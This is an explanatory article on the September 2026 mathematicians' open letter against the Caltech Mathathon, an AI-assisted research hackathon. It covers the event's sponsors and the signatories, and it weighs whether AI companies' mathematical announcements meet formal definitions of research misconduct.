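# The September 2026 open letter against the Caltech Mathathon

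## The Mathathon and how mathematical research works

The Caltech Mathathon was a hackathon for research-level mathematics that students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), most of them undergraduates, planned for October 2026. Teams would spend 40 hours working on open problems with AI models, which AI companies would provide for free. In September 2026 a group of mathematicians, many of them at Caltech, published the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), asking the organizers to suspend the event. It had 771 signatories when the forum Proofs and Prompts posted it on September 10. The signatories objected both to the Mathathon and to the way AI companies had been announcing mathematical results, which they called research misconduct. Both complaints rest on customs that mathematicians mostly learn from their advisers and seldom write down.

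### From open problem to accepted result

Mathematical research usually starts from an open problem, a question that has no published answer. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe to be true but have not yet proved. A proof must derive the statement from accepted assumptions and known theorems, with no gaps in the reasoning. A single counterexample also settles a conjecture, by showing that it is false. If a computer confirms a conjecture in a billion cases without proving it, the problem stays open.

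In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, UCLA mathematician Terence Tao described the traditional pattern of mathematical research as a small number of professionals working closely on difficult problems. Tao has long favored a complementary approach, in which a broad community takes on problems that may be less deep, and he thinks AI is better suited to it. The Mathathon's organizers had a more ambitious plan, in which many teams would use AI on the hard problems over one weekend.

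When mathematicians think they have a proof, they write it up and usually post it as a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has reviewed it. Most mathematics preprints go on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen submissions without checking the proofs. A preprint's date often establishes who was first, but not whether the proof is right. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 preprints about 372 problems to the code-sharing site GitHub. Less than a day later, it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

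Authors then explain the work at seminars and conferences, where specialists can question the steps they doubt. The letter's signatories counted such talks among a mathematician's duties. They also listed mentoring students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate) and taking care not to scoop colleagues by publishing a result first when one knows they are close to it.

Peer review is slower. The authors submit the paper to a journal, whose editor asks one or more independent experts, called referees, to judge whether the proof is correct, new and interesting enough to publish. Referees mostly work unpaid and may take a year or more over a long technical paper. They usually ask for changes. They sometimes find a fatal gap in the proof, and occasionally they miss one. Specialists often trust an important result well before the journal publishes it, because enough of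 them have read the preprint or questioned the authors in person.

In return, authors mostly get credit. Universities hire and promote mathematicians largely for the theorems they have proved, and mathematicians expect one another to name the earlier work they drew on. Nobody outside the profession enforces this expectation. Frank Calegari, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, complained that OpenAI's October papers "violate our community expectations of attribution." But he went on to argue in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (Calegari, 2026) that mathematicians would do better to spend their efforts on hiring, publishing and training, because they have far more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies.

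*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a common view among mathematicians that the real aim of their work is human understanding and that proofs have served as a proxy for it. This is part of why proofs earn credit. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, proposed giving good explanations the sort of academic credit that new proofs of open problems have had. Proofs worked tolerably well as a proxy when proving a hard theorem required understanding a good deal about it, but a person can now get a proof from an AI model and understand very little of it.

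### What a computer can check

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The author first writes the definitions and the exact statement of the theorem in code, then the argument, which can use a large library of theorems that other people have formalized. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. If the author skips a step, Lean rejects the proof or flags the gap. Readers who trust the kernel do not have to trust the author or even follow the argument, which is a large part of the appeal for AI-generated mathematics.

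The check covers less than a referee does. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to read the definitions and decide whether that statement matches the claim made in ordinary language. A successful check also does not show whether the result is new, whether somebody else deserves credit for the main idea, or why the theorem is true. A formal proof can therefore replace most of the work of verifying correctness, but people still have to handle attribution and explanation, and a large share of the dispute over the Mathathon concerns those two tasks.

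### The students' plan

The idea for the Mathathon came from Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old Caltech sophomore. Fellow student Brian Zhao told Quanta Magazine that in August 2026 Moreno-Earle suggested that they take some AI, "lock ourselves in a basement for 40 hours" and try some open problems. The two and a few other students asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for $1 million in AI credits. They expected a counteroffer of around $50,000, but Anthropic agreed to the full amount.

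AI credits are prepaid use of a company's models, counted in dollars. The company deducts from the balance based on how many tokens the models process and generate. A token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Unlike a cash grant, credits could be used by the students only on the donor's own product. They also cost the donor less than their face value if it charges more for its models than they cost to run.

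A hackathon is a short event at which teams build something, usually software, and present it to judges. Universities have held scientific hackathons for years. At the AI+Science Hackathon that the UChicago Data Science Institute (2025) supported, students had two weeks to apply machine learning to scientific discovery, and 34 of them from computer science, chemistry and astrophysics presented to mentors and judges at the final event. The Caltech students advertised theirs as the first hackathon ever devoted to research-level mathematics, which is roughly right, though the name and part of the idea were older. In October 2018, *Join A Free, All-online, Non-competitive Mathathon Organized Around Some Open Problems* (Read, 2018) invited the public to an online event on geometric problems about chains of simplexes, the family of shapes that includes the tetrahedron. Read's event had volunteer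 facilitators and no contest, and the large sums in AI credits at the Caltech event were new.

The organizers described their plan on the event's website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), in late August. They wrote that they were assembling "the top math talent worldwide" and invited applications. The home page listed no requirement that applicants have a degree or be at Caltech. The letter's signatories expected many participants to be undergraduates. Zhao later told Quanta Magazine that 2,000 people had applied to be participants or judges.

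A hundred teams would receive frontier models, the most capable then available, and spend 40 hours using them to solve open conjectures and build new mathematical theories. Each team would then defend its results before leading mathematicians, who would assess how well the team understood them. This resembles a doctoral thesis defense and addresses the worry that people will hand in proofs they cannot explain. Prizes would go at the event to the "most promising and well-explained results," with a second round after mathematicians had had time to verify the work.

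In the second round, the organizers relied on mathematicians outside the event to verify results, but the home page offered them nothing for doing so. According to the letter, the rules also did not require teams to post their results afterwards on arXiv, where specialists would normally look for them.

### The case the organizers made

To show why the moment was right, the organizers listed three recent results on the home page of the Caltech Mathathon:

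- On May 20, 2026 AI disproved Paul Erdős's planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can lie exactly one unit apart.
- On August 1 came the first explicit non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that shufflings of finite sets cannot imitate even approximately, which mathematicians had sought for 27 years.
- On August 23 came an argument that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, meaning that one can do calculus with complex numbers consistently everywhere on it, a question 78 years old.

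The organizers were open about the differing support for these results. They linked to a Lean file from OpenAI for the non-sofic group, part of a batch of proofs that mathematicians soon criticized for its citations. They linked to ordinary papers for the other two and marked the six-sphere result "unverified."

Some critics of the AI companies accepted the general premise that AI models could now do serious research mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They sharply criticized the companies but also wrote that the models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics."

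The organizers drew two questions from the three results and said the Mathathon would answer them. The first was how much AI could speed up the path from first idea to peer-reviewed publication, and the second was "What is the role of a mathematician when AI can solve conjectures faster?" A weekend could only partly answer the first. Forty hours might be enough to find an idea, prove it and perhaps write a rough draft, but talks and peer review take months, and AI credits for the contestants seem unlikely to speed up refereeing. The second question assumes that AI can solve conjectures faster, which is its most contentious point, and the signatories focused on that assumption.

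### Sponsors, dates and money

In a copy of the home page from September 1, the organizers listed ten supporters, with Anthropic first. DARPA, the US military's research agency, appeared through its expMath program, which funds the development of AI that could speed up progress in pure mathematics. The others were Cognition, which makes the AI software-writing agent Devin; the venture capital firm 8VC; and Conway, Oratomic, dmodel, Normal, Extraordinary and Conjectures.io. Quanta Magazine described the backers other than Anthropic and OpenAI as startups and tech companies. The organizers did not state on the page what each supporter was giving.

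OpenAI was missing from that list on September 1, when the event was scheduled for October 9 to 11 with "$1M+" in AI credits. Ten days later, the signatories of the letter gave the start date as October 30 and the credits as $2 million from Anthropic and OpenAI together. McKay (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’* that it was unclear at the time how the two companies had divided that sum. Quanta Magazine later reported that OpenAI had matched Anthropic's $1 million. It also reported that OpenAI made its pledge before the website launched in late August, which is hard to reconcile with the September 1 list. Either the pledge came a little later, or the students were slow to update the page.

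McKay reported that every team would get $20,000 in tokens, which for 100 teams matches the larger total of $2 million. The original $1 million would have given each of those teams $10,000. The allowance was for a whole team, whereas the signatories wrote that no reasonable future of the field has "every research mathematician" receiving $20,000 in credits to prove a result. In a team of four, each member's share would have been $5,000, still far more than most mathematicians could spend on a weekend's work.

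The organizers also changed the second stage of the contest, or at least how they described it. According to Business Insider's account, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助* (2026), a number of teams with promising, well-explained answers would advance after the first 40 hours and receive six months and additional credits to take the research further. On the September 1 home page, the organizers had mentioned the later prizes but not the six-month period. Six months is a much more realistic span for turning a promising argument into a paper, so a critic who considered only the 40 hours would have been judging an incomplete version of the event. The extra credits would also have prolonged the teams' reliance on the sponsors' models.

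The organizers also softened their stated aim. By September 11, the day after OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, McKay described the Mathathon as a competition to answer the single question of how to use AI tools responsibly "to augment human understanding of mathematics." The application page carried similar wording, according to 凤凰网, and may have done so from the start. The signatories had quoted the older question about mathematicians and faster AI. Further changes followed over the next weeks, and the organizers eventually moved a redesigned event to mid-November.

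## What the letter says, who wrote it and who signed it

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* runs to fewer than 1,000 words before the signatures. It opens with the event's date, the $2 million in AI credits and a prediction of "destructive impacts for the mathematical community." The next three paragraphs are about AI companies rather than the students. The signatories' case against the event depends on their view that the companies sponsoring it were already damaging mathematics and that the Mathathon would add to the damage.

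### The complaint against the companies

According to the signatories, AI companies treat research mathematics as a chance to advertise. They described an arms race to be first to prove prominent conjectures, with new AI-generated results appearing on social media every week. Companies often explain these results poorly, they wrote, and the announcements hurt the careers of people already working on the same proofs. The signatories also accused the companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research." They did not say what the misinformation was, but from the rest of the letter, it seems to be the idea that mathematicians exist to settle as many famous conjectures as possible in the shortest time.

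The signatories wrote that the companies had also not given talks, mentored others or taken care not to scoop colleagues, all of which mathematicians expect of one another. They concluded that the intent "is clearly to extract the prestige of newly proven results." They inferred this from the companies' behavior and offered no direct evidence, such as statements by company staff.

The signatories wrote that after each announcement, research mathematicians must verify the claims, explain them to colleagues and sometimes discredit them entirely, without pay or credit. They also wrote that the race cuts short peer review, which needs time and effort, and accused AI companies of "engaging in research misconduct."

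The last two words of that charge, "research misconduct", link to an August 2026 Scientific American article, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, about ten results that OpenAI had released at the start of that month, including the non-sofic group. Experts complained that two of the proofs reused recent ideas without properly citing them. The signatories did not repeat this complaint in the letter. Just before the charge, they wrote about haste, neglect of understanding and unpaid labor, and they mentioned missing credit only for the people who check results. Anyone who does not follow the link will therefore take "research misconduct" to mean something much broader than plagiarism. The article is also about OpenAI alone, whereas the signatories accused AI companies in general. Judging the charge in either the narrow or the broad sense requires evidence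 from outside the letter.

### Why the signatories wanted the Mathathon stopped

The signatories expected the event to follow the same pattern, with students taking the companies' role. Teams would quickly produce AI-generated mathematics, and other mathematicians would spend the following weeks and months verifying it. AI companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates because, in the signatories' view, the companies cared only about whether Claude or ChatGPT had proved "the most flashy result." People already working on the same problems might have to drop their projects abruptly. The signatories considered this a loss even if the AI-generated proof was correct, because a slower human approach could have produced its own insights. They also saw the $20,000 in credits for each team as a sign of financial inequity in the kind of research that AI companies promote.

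They went on to list five concerns, some of which repeat the earlier paragraphs:

- The event would create "slop mathematics" and feed the arms race. Undergraduates may lack the expertise to check their results carefully and need not post them on arXiv, so the checking would again fall to others.
- Corporate interests would intrude further. Events like this give AI companies financial and social leverage over mathematics, and the companies' goals do not necessarily match those of science. Mathematicians ought to engage critically with the companies and their tools, and the signatories doubted that contestants would learn to do so at the Mathathon.
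- Forty hours is not enough time to understand a problem deeply, solve it and communicate the solution. The signatories thought most researchers would agree. They added that producing mathematics industrially on such timescales brings the community no value and does broad harm.
- The event would spread misinformation about research. Their example was the question about mathematicians and faster AI on the home page of the Caltech Mathathon. The signatories called the claim behind it "both motivated and empirically dubious."
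- The event would fail young mathematicians. The profession is far from agreeing on how to judge AI-generated results or how to deal with AI companies, so taking part in something so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI could harm a student's reputation later. The signatories called this exploitation of people at the very beginning of their careers.

The organizers could have addressed some of these concerns by changing the rules, for instance by requiring every team to post a preprint or by giving teams months to work. The objections to sponsorship were much harder to address, since an event of this size depended on the free credits.

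The signatories wrote that people at Caltech and elsewhere in research mathematics had already taken their concerns directly to the organizers, and that some signatories had offered "alternative options to restructure the Mathathon." The signatories found the organizers' responses "inadequate and unacceptable." They did not describe the options, name the people who proposed them or quote the responses, so it is hard to tell from the letter how far apart the two sides were. The organizers gave their own view in a public reply on September 10.

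In the closing paragraph, the signatories first called on the student organizers to "suspend this event," which could mean a postponement. They then asked them to "give up this harmful enterprise entirely," which rules out a postponement. They addressed both requests only to the students. Although most of the letter's accusations concern AI companies, the signatories asked nothing of Anthropic, OpenAI or Caltech's administration. They also did not ask mathematicians to stop using AI.

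### When the letter came out

Accounts of the letter give three dates, September 8, 9 and 10, which fit together fairly well. The forum Proofs and Prompts received the letter on September 8, and the version it posted is dated September 10. Business Insider, as relayed by 凤凰网, reported that the letter came out on Wednesday, September 9. The forum's version already had 771 signatures, so people must have circulated the text beforehand, most likely as the shared online document in which the signatures appear. A lag of about two days between receipt and posting is normal for the forum. Its editors noted that they received the two pieces in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on September 15 and 16, and they posted both on September 18.

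September 8 was also the day OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a dispute over credit broke out at once. The drafters did not mention this in the letter, which suggests that they had finished the text before the news or decided to leave it as it was. But anyone who signed on September 9 or 10 could well have had the dispute in mind, and it may have raised the number of signatures.

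### Who wrote it

The letter has no byline. According to 凤凰网, Business Insider attributed its release to current and former Caltech mathematicians without naming an individual author. The first signatory is Tasmin Chu, a PhD student in mathematics at Caltech. Seven of the next nine are also Caltech PhD students. The other two are Yujin Kim, a postdoc at Princeton, and David Fisher, a professor at Rice University.

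The names are listed in the order of signing, so these ten people were probably among the first to see the text, and some of them probably helped to write it. The order does not prove this, because a drafter could have sent the letter to friends and signed after them, and an early signatory may only have opened the document quickly.

The letter's wording also makes it more likely that Chu helped draft it. In August, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Chu had already used the term "slop mathematics" for work that people generate quickly with language models and release without refining or understanding it. Chu also complained about people who post important counterexamples on social media and never write them up, so that "the mathematical community steps in to pick up the pieces." The signatories made nearly the same complaint a month later. But the essay was public, and any of the other early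 signatories could have borrowed from it. The sources do confirm that the letter came from mathematicians with ties to Caltech and that Chu signed it first.

### Chu's August essays

Chu studies percolation, the theory of how connected clusters form in random networks, and directs a Caltech program for Los Angeles high school students, as Tran reported in *Summer of Math Shows Local High Schoolers How to Think Like Mathematicians*. Two essays from August 2026 set out Chu's views at much greater length than the letter and are more radical.

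Chu wrote the earlier essay, *Mathematicians need to act*, after hearing of OpenAI's non-sofic group. It describes waking up to a friend's text message about the result and feeling first shocked, then angry. Chu called the essay a polemic but accepted that the result was impressive. The price stood out most, at roughly $2,000 in tokens for all ten of OpenAI's results.

Chu shared the common view that mathematics is for human understanding, and argued that AI could reduce this understanding even while producing many more theorems. Chu was worried partly about training. Advisers often give PhD students a fairly tractable problem, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case, and students learn to do research by solving it. Language models are best at this kind of problem. If people use them to write up such results, the standard for a publishable paper may rise beyond what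 beginners can meet. Chu also expected talented people to leave if they came to believe that they added nothing.

Another worry was secrecy, and Chu gave an example from work in progress. Chu had a promising strategy for proving a new result. A colleague who heard about it would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write up the proof, and other mathematicians would think it in poor taste to do so before an early-career researcher could. A frontier model might write the proof for about $200 in tokens. Mathematicians who used to share half-finished ideas freely therefore have a reason to keep them to themselves.

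Chu expected people to lose a direct contest with AI at proving theorems, possibly within two to five years, because each person has to learn the background from nothing and then dies, whereas a model needs to learn it only once. Chu concluded that mathematicians should avoid such a contest and persuade governments and nonprofits to keep employing them even if AI is better at the job. By contrast, the letter's signatories called it empirically dubious that AI can solve conjectures faster than people. The two views are compatible, since Chu was making a forecast and the signatories were writing about the present, but the difference in emphasis is a reason not to treat the letter as a statement of Chu's personal position.

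The essay also addressed the objection that mathematicians have a duty to use the best tools they can get. Chu borrowed three cases from Marcel Goh, a PhD student at McGill University, in which an AI tool would let a doctor diagnose twice as many patients more accurately, an office worker produce twice as much for the same effort, or a digital artist finish a week's work in a day. Chu agreed with Goh that the doctor would be wrong to refuse the tool, but thought the other two cases were much less clear. Chu thought most pure mathematicians resemble the office worker or the artist, because their theorems rarely affect anyone's life directly.

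Chu ended by telling mathematicians not to work for AI companies, to refuse all gifts and partnerships from them, and to use language models judiciously or not at all. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* listed these instructions on August 12. Refusing gifts would rule out an event like the Mathathon, whose website went up later that month.

*The AI dissenter viewpoint* had also appeared by August 12, and in it Chu went further, calling for an "ongoing moratorium on asking LLMs to prove novel mathematical theorems." (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) It would last until mathematicians had agreed on professional norms. The case for it had three strands:

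- People understand mathematics better when they produce it themselves, and they learn it within a community of others who do. Few would choose a career of reading AI-generated proofs of solved problems.
- AI companies trained their models on mathematicians' papers and textbooks, and the models may now cost mathematicians their jobs.
- It is irresponsible to try to build AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. When mathematicians prove a major theorem with a company's model, they add to its market value and its influence, so they share some of the responsibility.

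Chu saw this as a cooperation problem, because a mathematician who abstains from AI while rivals use it will publish less and fall behind. Restraint therefore works only if nearly everyone joins. Chu conceded that this was unlikely, since people can use AI secretly and other countries may not go along with a ban. Chu mainly wanted to widen the range of opinions mathematicians were willing to discuss, and argued that the difficulty of a course of action does not affect whether it is right.

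Chu thought the strongest objection in the essay was that a ban would itself hold back human understanding, because mathematicians would discover less. One answer was that discoveries matter little if nobody is left in the profession to understand them. But Chu thought it more honest to concede that mathematics would advance more slowly without AI, and that the moral reasons for abstaining would have to outweigh that.

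The essay also makes proposals that mathematicians could support without accepting the moratorium. Chu wanted universities to reward teaching, exposition and textbook writing as well as new theorems, and suggested limiting how many papers a person may publish in a year. Chu also endorsed the mathematician Max Weinreich's plan for every department to have a committee on AI use. As possible ways to pressure the companies, Chu listed a boycott, demands for payment, and publishing faulty mathematics to spoil the models' training data. That last idea is hard to reconcile with a complaint about slop that other people have to check.

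The letter asked much less of its signers. A mathematician who used ChatGPT every day could consistently object to the Mathathon, and there were probably many such mathematicians. Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter by the number theorist Michael Harris, described the mood at a conference in Utah in the second week of August. Some participants were ready for a moratorium like Chu's. Others, including all four colleagues Harris had lunch with one day, paid for AI services and used them in moderation in their research. Harris thought that almost everyone there hated the AI industry, whatever they felt about the technology. This is one committed AI critic's account of one conference, but a letter aimed at companies and a single event would have suited those participants much better than a moratorium. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of support for Chu's wider program.

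### The forum and one of its founders

The letter appeared on Proofs and Prompts, a public forum for mathematicians to discuss AI. Four mathematicians, Raphael Appenzeller, Francesco Fournier-Facio, Simon Machado and Anand Rao Tadipatri, had started it only a few weeks earlier. Chu published *The AI dissenter viewpoint* mainly there and turned off comments on the copy in Chu's own newsletter to keep the discussion in one place.

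Fournier-Facio, a group theorist and postdoc at the University of Cambridge, was the 23rd person to sign the letter. He was also one of the critics quoted in the article that the signatories linked to the words "research misconduct." He told Scientific American that OpenAI was now taking part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. He did all this openly, under his own name, but it means that the article, the letter and the forum are not fully independent of one another. His quoted remarks were milder than the letter. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in their paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University was the critic who spoke of research misconduct.

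The forum's editors have also published opposing views. They posted the organizers' reply the same day as the letter. A week later Proofs and Prompts published a piece by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the Fields medalists' objections to AI "will not age well."

### The signatories and what 771 counts

Anyone in the Caltech community could sign the letter, including undergraduates, graduate students, faculty, researchers and members of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. They did not have to be mathematicians. The letter was also open to the mathematical research community worldwide, from PhD students upward, so mathematics undergraduates at other universities could not sign.

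Eight of the first ten signatories were at Caltech, but only one of the next 25 was, so the letter spread beyond the campus almost immediately. These 35 signatories worked in seven countries: 15 in the United States, seven in the United Kingdom, five in France, four in Germany, two in Canada, and one each in Lebanon and Sweden. Eleven were PhD students, six were postdocs, and fifteen were professors of some kind, about half of them full professors. The other three were an institute director, a research group leader, and a teaching and research assistant.

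People seem to have passed the letter to colleagues in their own departments and specialties. Four of the first 35 signatories were at Cambridge and three at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Several worked in or near group theory, the field of OpenAI's non-sofic result, including Fournier-Facio and Henry Wilton, Cambridge's professor of topology and group theory. The first 35 are therefore not a fair sample of everyone who signed, and the proportions could be quite different among later signatories.

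The best-known of the early signatories is Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, who won the Fields Medal in 2018 and signed 34th. Silicon Reckoner had already cited his view that AI has strongly negative effects on "humanity, democracy and the planet." Antoine Song, who signed 12th, is a Caltech professor known for proving Shing-Tung Yau's conjecture that every closed three-dimensional space contains infinitely many minimal surfaces, which are shapes like soap films. His signature shows that the opposition at Caltech included faculty as well as graduate students.

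The letter had 771 signatures on September 10, all gathered within days. That is a large number for a dispute about a student event, but it can't be treated as a poll result, because nobody recorded how many people read the letter and decided not to sign. The letter also contains no explanation of how anyone checked the signatories' affiliations. Given the eligibility rule, some of the 771 may not be mathematicians, though most of the early ones clearly are.

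No exact later count seems to have been published. In late November, the notes to the Learning Curve podcast episode *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod* still gave the number only as "hundreds of mathematicians." The letter may have stopped attracting signatures soon after September 10, when OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship. From September 11, critics of the companies could sign a broader text, the Fields medalists' declaration, which had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

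## The charge of research misconduct

The letter's most serious accusation is that AI companies "are engaging in research misconduct." A US university can dismiss a researcher it finds guilty of research misconduct, and federal agencies can bar them from grants. In that setting, the term has a precise meaning, much narrower than the everyday one. Whether the accusation is fair depends largely on which meaning a reader has in mind.

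### The federal definition

US federal policy recognizes three kinds of research misconduct. Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification means manipulating the research, or changing or omitting results, so that the research record is inaccurate. Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024) gives the definition of plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results or words" without appropriate credit. A person can therefore plagiarize without copying a sentence, which matters in mathematics because the idea behind a proof is usually more important than the text.

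The most detailed version of the policy is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It governs research that the Public Health Service supports, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. ORI (2024), the Office of Research Integrity in the US Department of Health and Human Services, published a revised text in September 2024, and institutions have had to apply it to new allegations since January 1, 2026. Under this text, a finding of misconduct has three further requirements:

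- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

According to National Law Review, acting recklessly means acting "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Someone who was careless but unaware of the risk would not meet this test. The policy also excludes "honest error or differences of opinion," as Report on Research Compliance (2024) noted. The institution or the department has to prove its case, and whoever decides it must consider credible evidence of honest error. The definition of plagiarism does not cover authorship and credit disputes, such as those between former collaborators.

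Part 93 applies to anyone who seeks or receives Public Health Service money for biomedical or behavioral research. ORI's definition of an institution includes "industrial laboratories" and independent researchers, so companies are not automatically exempt. But the results at issue are in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI found them with its own model, and there is no sign that health agencies paid for any of the work. The National Science Foundation, which funds far more mathematics, has its own rule covering the same three offenses, but that rule is also limited to work connected with the agency's grants. Federal agencies therefore probably could not investigate.

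An open letter would not start an investigation anyway, because under ORI's rules a person must bring an allegation directly to an official at the institution or the department. The signatories were not trying to file a case, and one can still ask whether the companies' conduct would meet the federal definition of research misconduct if it applied to them.

### Two wider codes

ALLEA, a federation of European academies, publishes the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which it revised in 2023. The code starts from the same three offenses. Its short definition of plagiarism, using other people's work or ideas without proper credit, does not require intent. The code also lists other unacceptable practices, including selective or inaccurate citation and misrepresenting research achievements. ALLEA intended the code for research in every setting, but it is binding only where an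 employer or funder has adopted it.

The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines are closer to the signatories' field than the federal rule is. They define plagiarism more narrowly, as knowingly presenting another person's mathematical discovery as one's own, so recklessness is not enough. Under the guidelines, mathematicians should also keep up with work related to their research, give appropriate credit even to unpublished material, and publish the full details of an announced result without unreasonable delay. They should avoid language that suppresses or improperly detracts from the work of others, and promptly correct their errors. A mathematician can breach any of these duties without plagiarizing. The society has no power over a company that ignores the guidelines.

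### The complaints in the letter's own text

The table compares the letter's complaints about peer review and unpaid labor with the three codes, along with the complaint about missing citations in the Scientific American article. It lists overstated publicity, also part of the article, as a separate complaint.

| Complaint | US federal definition | European code | American Mathematical Society |
|---|---|---|---|
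| Companies announce results before peer review | Outside the three offenses | Not misconduct | No breach if full details follow promptly |
| Mathematicians check the results unpaid | Outside the three offenses | Not misconduct, though researchers should share in reviewing | No relevant duty |
| Papers use earlier ideas without credit | Plagiarism, and misconduct if at least reckless | Plagiarism, or inaccurate citation | Plagiarism if knowing, otherwise a failure to give credit |
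| Publicity overstates what is new | Probably outside the three offenses | Misrepresenting achievements | Language that detracts from others' work |

The complaint about peer review does not describe misconduct under any of the codes. A company that announces a theorem before peer review has not invented, distorted or stolen anything, and mathematicians do much the same whenever they post a preprint. OpenAI also met the guideline about full details, because it published a paper of nearly 250 pages along with its August results. The signatories had good reason to dislike press releases, which reach a much larger audience than a preprint before specialists can object. But announcing a result this way breaches these codes only if the announcement is misleading.

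The complaint about unpaid labor is not much stronger. Referees have always worked mostly without pay, and nobody is obliged to check a result that a company posts on its website. Under the European code, researchers should do their share of reviewing, so a company that published many papers and refereed none would fall short of good practice. That is a reasonable criticism, but even the European code's definition of misconduct does not cover it.

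The signatories may have used the phrase loosely, to mean that the companies behave badly. But they attached it to an article in which an expert alleges plagiarism, and at least one of them, Chu, had written in early August that language models frequently misattribute theorems or omit citations, and that this is convenient for companies that profit from hype. The accusation therefore depends mainly on the evidence in the article.

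### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI announced the results on August 1. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra, its next major model, produced the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which also formalized each argument in Lean. The results were:

- a new upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space
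- much better limits on the size of error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise
- the first group known not to be sofic
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that algebras of a certain kind determine the groups they come from
- new lower limits on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant
- a proof that players of certain quantum games become exponentially unlikely to win many copies at once
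- a proof that a problem about grids of points, important for cryptography, is hard to solve even approximately
- a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of certain convex shapes
- a faster-growing lower limit for multicolor Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a colored network can be before a one-color triangle must appear
- results on two conjectures about networks that avoid certain patterns

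The citation complaints in the article concern the ball-packing limit and the non-sofic group. Henry Yuen, who works on the quantum games, criticized the exposition instead. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he was in awe of the result but wished that OpenAI had spent "a couple more prompts" on the write-up. He wrote that a paper which does not explain its new ideas at the start would normally make him suspect that the authors had something to hide. Poor exposition is not plagiarism, but it makes it harder for readers to see which ideas came from others.

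### Packing balls and the Mellin transform

The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of a space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is about 74%, which a grocer's stack of oranges achieves. Mathematicians also study the problem in many more dimensions, where a point is a longer list of numbers. Exact answers there are rare, so they look for upper limits on the fraction, called the density.

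A method by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies turns this into a search for a function that meets two conditions. The function must be zero or negative beyond a certain distance, and its Fourier transform, which describes it as a combination of waves, must never be negative. Any such function gives an upper limit on the density of every packing, and a better function gives a tighter one.

Astra determined how low a limit this method can reach as the number of dimensions grows. OpenAI's companion document, *How the Ideas Came Together*, calculates that the density in *d* dimensions is at most about 2 to the power −0.6044*d*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* called this the first improvement to the general upper bound since 1978. The 1978 bound was about 2 to the power −0.5990*d*, so in 1,000 dimensions the new limit is roughly 40 times lower, leaving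 aside lower-order terms.

The Cohn–Elkies method is difficult to use because it places conditions on a function and its Fourier transform at the same time. Astra's proof handles this with the Mellin transform, which breaks a function down by scale much as the Fourier transform breaks it down by frequency. After this change, taking the Fourier transform amounts to a reflection and multiplication by a known factor. This makes the conditions on the function and on its Fourier transform easier to compare, which the later steps rely on.

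On August 3, in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected to how OpenAI had presented this step. He wrote that OpenAI had offered the use of the Mellin transform as its first new idea, although it "already appeared prominently" in a paper that he and Cohn had posted in 2016. He also thought that OpenAI should have made clear sooner which ideas came from Cohn and his collaborators. When Miller searched Google for the names Cohn and Elkies together with "Mellin Transform," the 2016 paper was the first result, though an hour later OpenAI's own document ranked above it.

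The earlier paper, *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing* (Cohn and Miller, 2016), was mainly about 8 and 24 dimensions, where unusually symmetrical packings exist. Cohn and Miller said that its fifth section examined certain coefficients of the best functions and values of their Mellin transform, both of which showed unexplained patterns involving fractions. They applied the same tool to the same family of functions, but did not use it to prove a limit for all high dimensions. A careful author would have cited them, but it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI had simply taken over their proof.

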